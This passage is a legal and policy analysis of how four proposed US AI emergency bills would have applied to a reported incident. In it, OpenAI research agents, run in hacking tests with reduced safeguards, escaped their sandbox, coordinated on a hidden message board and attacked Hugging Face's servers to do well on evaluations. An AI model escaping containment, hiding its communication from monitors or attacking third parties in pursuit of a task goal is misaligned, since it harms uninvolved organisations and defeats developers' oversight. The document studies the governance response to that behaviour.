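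None of the four texts was in force at the time, so the comparison assumes that each was already law, with officials appointed and any rules and auditors in place. One case can't show which design is best, since a clause that suits a finished attack may work badly against one still under way.

### What happened

According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the first warning signs came in May, when agents used a shared software store inside the company to communicate with one another in ways nobody expected. In early July, agents compromised the store and caused an outage. They then used a different flaw to escape their test environment and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

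OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, attributed the attack mainly to a research model used only internally and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could hack.

OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved.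 The newspaper says the attack lasted six days rather than three, but this does not affect the deadlines below, which run from 20 July.

The investigation was independent, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the agents' first unexpected messages in May.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI, unaware of its own role, contacted Hugging Face to ask about it. On 19 July, OpenAI identified the attack on its internal software store and began cancelling the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI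 realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

An order under either House bill must target a particular developer, so until 20 July officials had nobody to send one to. The 2024 bill's general moratorium would have avoided this problem by stopping every frontier developer. But officials would have struggled to justify closing an entire industry to stop one unidentified company, especially when the attack had already ended.

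### What OpenAI did on its own

After the breach, OpenAI said it was adding stronger protections to future training and evaluations, according to a statement quoted by Roll Call. By 23 July it was also investigating the breach with Hugging Face, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Neither step was a pause, and an official who wanted to stop the hacking tests would have needed an order or OpenAI's agreement.

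A company can restrict its own work more broadly than an official could justify, because it does not have to prove that a catastrophe is near. It can also lift the restrictions whenever it chooses, which an order would prevent.

### Under the 2024 bill

The published accounts of the 2024 bill suggest that either the President or the Administrator could have acted, but the accounts differ on what the Administrator could do alone.

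The breach was clearly the kind of danger the bill covers, since it was a cyberattack by autonomous agents and the bill's examples of major security risks include cyberattacks and fully autonomous agents. It is less clear that the risk was still imminent on 20 July, because the attack had been over for a week and OpenAI was already cancelling credentials. An official could argue that the same model might escape again in its next test, and that OpenAI had only just learned where it had gone the first time. If a presidential declaration requires only an "AI-related national security risk", as in thezvi's summary, the President could have justified emergency action more easily than the Administrator.

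The most suitable measure would have been an order to stop a particular action, in this case running the research model in hacking tests until OpenAI could isolate it properly. Withdrawing a deployment permit would not have affected a model that OpenAI used only internally. Suspending the permit to possess the model's weights might have required OpenAI to give them up, even though investigators needed them to work out what had happened.

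The end date depends on whose account is right. Without the President's approval, an order signed on 20 July would have lapsed on 20 September by Green-Lowe's account and on 20 January 2027 by Chilson's. By thezvi's reading, if the President had declared an emergency on 20 July, it could have lasted until 20 July 2027 without a vote in Congress.

The bill's permit rules might have helped more than its emergency clause. The research model would probably have counted as a high-concern system, so OpenAI would have needed a training permit. Reviewers would then have considered OpenAI's plan for unexpected capabilities. If that plan had required a halt when agents began communicating without approval, OpenAI would have had to stop in May, about two months before the attack.

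### Under the 2025 bill

The 2025 bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and OpenAI would almost certainly have been too large to qualify. The Center for AI Policy's announcement omits which official would hold the emergency power, what would trigger it, what measures it would allow and how long they could last, so only the emergency section of the full text could show how the power would have applied to the breach.

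The ordinary rules in the announcement would have offered limited help. Auditors would check a developer's safeguards before it received a deployment permit, but OpenAI was not deploying the research model. The security standards for data centres, which are meant to prevent unauthorised access, might have made OpenAI's internal systems harder to compromise, but they could easily fail to cover agents that start inside.

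The promised compensation for innocent parties probably would not have covered Hugging Face. The company was plainly innocent, but the announcement presents compensation as part of government intervention, and OpenAI's agents caused the harm. Hugging Face would probably have had to rely on the bill's separate liability rules, which would set a standard of care for developers. The emergency provision would better fit an OpenAI customer that lost service because of a halt order.

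### Under the AI Kill Switch Act

The Secretary of Homeland Security could have acted after the required consultations. The Act requires the Secretary to work through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would have helped because the agency already deals with hacking.

It is doubtful that the bill was written in response to the breach, although Rep. Lieu's office presented it that way and attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol. The House text on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Its drafters could not have had this breach in mind when they excluded incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

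OpenAI would have had a serious argument that the exclusion applied. The agents were taking part in a planned evaluation and attacked Hugging Face to do well in it. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were neither a controlled environment nor a simulation, so the attack was no longer red-teaming. OpenAI could still argue that it counted as "other structured testing", a phrase left undefined.

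The government has the better argument, because the exclusion exists to protect tests, and breaking into another company's servers was not part of the test OpenAI designed. But a court could disagree, and its ruling on this point would decide the case. To remove the doubt, a sponsor would have to amend the definitions of both "covered incident" and "loss-of-control scenario", since each contains the exclusion.

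Even without the exclusion, the Secretary would have had to identify a covered incident. Nobody had reported deaths or damage close to $100 million. The closest match was loss of control, which requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. In July, OpenAI maintained that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). If so, the models pursued the goal OpenAI had set, and only their method was unauthorised. OpenAI's August statement gave that argument less support, because it described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

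The secret message board might have supported a different finding, that the agents had concealed their actions from a monitoring mechanism. But Fortune reports that OpenAI first disclosed the board on 5 August. A Secretary deciding on 20 July would have known about it only if OpenAI had already found it and shared the information.

OpenAI could also have objected that the Act does not clearly cover internal models, although a research model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol probably cost enough in computing power to count as covered technology.

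If the Act did apply, the Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to suspend a "use pattern", such as running these models as agents in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. A broader order could have shut down the wrong model. For example, an order against GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have cut off its users without stopping the research model. The Secretary can subpoena documents, so a sensible first step would have been to find out which models caused the breach.

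OpenAI's incident report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after it learned of the breach. The company told the public much sooner, since a 23 July statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu referred to OpenAI's disclosure "this week". A legal deadline is still useful when a company would rather stay silent, but 15 days is too long for a report meant to help an official decide on an emergency order.

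An order issued on 20 July would have had no end date. OpenAI would have had until 22 July to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it had asked on that day, the Secretary would have had until 27 July to answer, and silence would have counted as a refusal. OpenAI would have had until 18 September to petition the appeals court. Defying the order for 60 days would have exposed it to fines of up to $1.2 billion (60 × $20 million), although the Secretary would first have had to offer it a hearing.

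### Under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could have acted after consulting the Under Secretary. The U.S. House text expressly covers internal use, so OpenAI could not have objected that it had never released the research model. The Act also does not exclude incidents during tests from its emergency power.

The reporting rules would also have applied. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report a loss of control once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If it first had good reason when it made the connection with Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 23 July. The government could argue for 22 July, because OpenAI had identified the attack on its own systems a day before it made that connection. An auditor that concluded on 20 July that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would also have had until 23 July to refer the matter to the Secretary.

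The Act would have let Hugging Face report first, since members of the public can use the same confidential reporting system. Hugging Face could have described the attack on 16 July, although it couldn't have named the developer. The Under Secretary has to review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. Requiring a review of reports from victims of attacks would be a sensible change.

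The agents' conduct fits the Act's definition of catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But to meet the trigger, the Secretary would also have had to find a risk of harm on the Act's scale, which starts at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses. The reported harm from the breach itself was far below that threshold.

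The Secretary's case would have rested on what the model might do next. It had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to reach another company's live systems, and a similar attack on a hospital network or a bank could do far more damage. Against that, OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, and the agents seemed to be trying to get test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is only modestly reassuring, because an agent can cause serious damage while pursuing a harmless goal.

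Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have had to give OpenAI notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too imminent to wait. The attack was a week old, so that exception would have been hard to justify. Most likely, OpenAI would have tightened its test environment during the notice period and the Secretary would have issued no order.

If the Secretary had acted anyway, the order could have barred OpenAI from running the named models in hacking tests unless specified barriers separated them from the internet. A provisional order received on 20 July would have lapsed by 3 September. Defying it for all 45 days would have cost OpenAI up to $450 million in civil penalties, counting one violation a day, and anyone who defied it wilfully would have risked prison.

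OpenAI could have shortened the order by applying for a hearing immediately. The Secretary would then have had to decide by 19 August, and the order would have lapsed by 26 August, the day OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports. The hearing would therefore have taken place before the fullest account of the breach was public. The Secretary could have continued the restrictions with a final order, but only by making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before the provisional order lapsed.

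### The dates and the answers

The deadlines in the first table come from the bill texts for the House bills and from conflicting published accounts for the 2024 bill.

| Period | What it measures | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | FRONTIER Act: auditor's referral | 20 July, if the auditor reached its finding then | 23 July 2026 |
| 15 days | AI Kill Switch Act: developer's incident report | 20 July | 4 August 2026 |
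| 45 days | FRONTIER Act: longest provisional order | 20 July | 3 September 2026 |
| 60 days | AI Kill Switch Act: deadline for going to court | 20 July | 18 September 2026 |
| Two months | 2024 bill: halt without presidential approval (Green-Lowe) | 20 July | 20 September 2026 |
| 90 days | FRONTIER Act: final order, before any renewal | 3 September, the last possible day | 2 December 2026 |
| Six months | 2024 bill: halt by the Administrator (Chilson) | 20 July | 20 January 2027 |
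| One year | 2024 bill: declared emergency (thezvi) | 20 July | 20 July 2027 |

In the second table, "clear" means the bill's text settles the answer, and "open" means lawyers could reasonably dispute the answer or the published accounts leave it unsettled.

| Text | Who could have acted | Was the trigger met on 20 July? | Measure that would have fitted | When an order of 20 July would have ended |
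|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | Open: the President, and perhaps the Administrator alone | Open: the right kind of danger, but perhaps not imminent | Open: a stop to hacking tests of the research model | Open: between 20 September 2026 and 20 July 2027 |
| 2025 bill | Open: no official named in the announcement | Open: "AI emergency" not defined there | Open: none listed there | Open: no period given there |
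| AI Kill Switch Act | Clear: the Secretary of Homeland Security | Open: depends on the testing exclusion | Open: suspension of a use pattern, if the Act covers internal models | Clear: no end date |
| FRONTIER Act | Clear: the Secretary of Commerce | Open: the conduct fits, but the scale of harm is a forecast | Clear: a ban on hacking tests without specified barriers | Clear: by 3 September, unless a final order followed |

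Some of these answers would be different if OpenAI had traced the attack on 12 July, while it was still under way. The danger would clearly have been imminent under the 2024 bill. The Secretary of Commerce would have had a good reason to skip the notice period, but would still have needed to predict harm on the scale the FRONTIER Act requires. It would have been just as unclear whether the testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act applied, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had to decide while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems.
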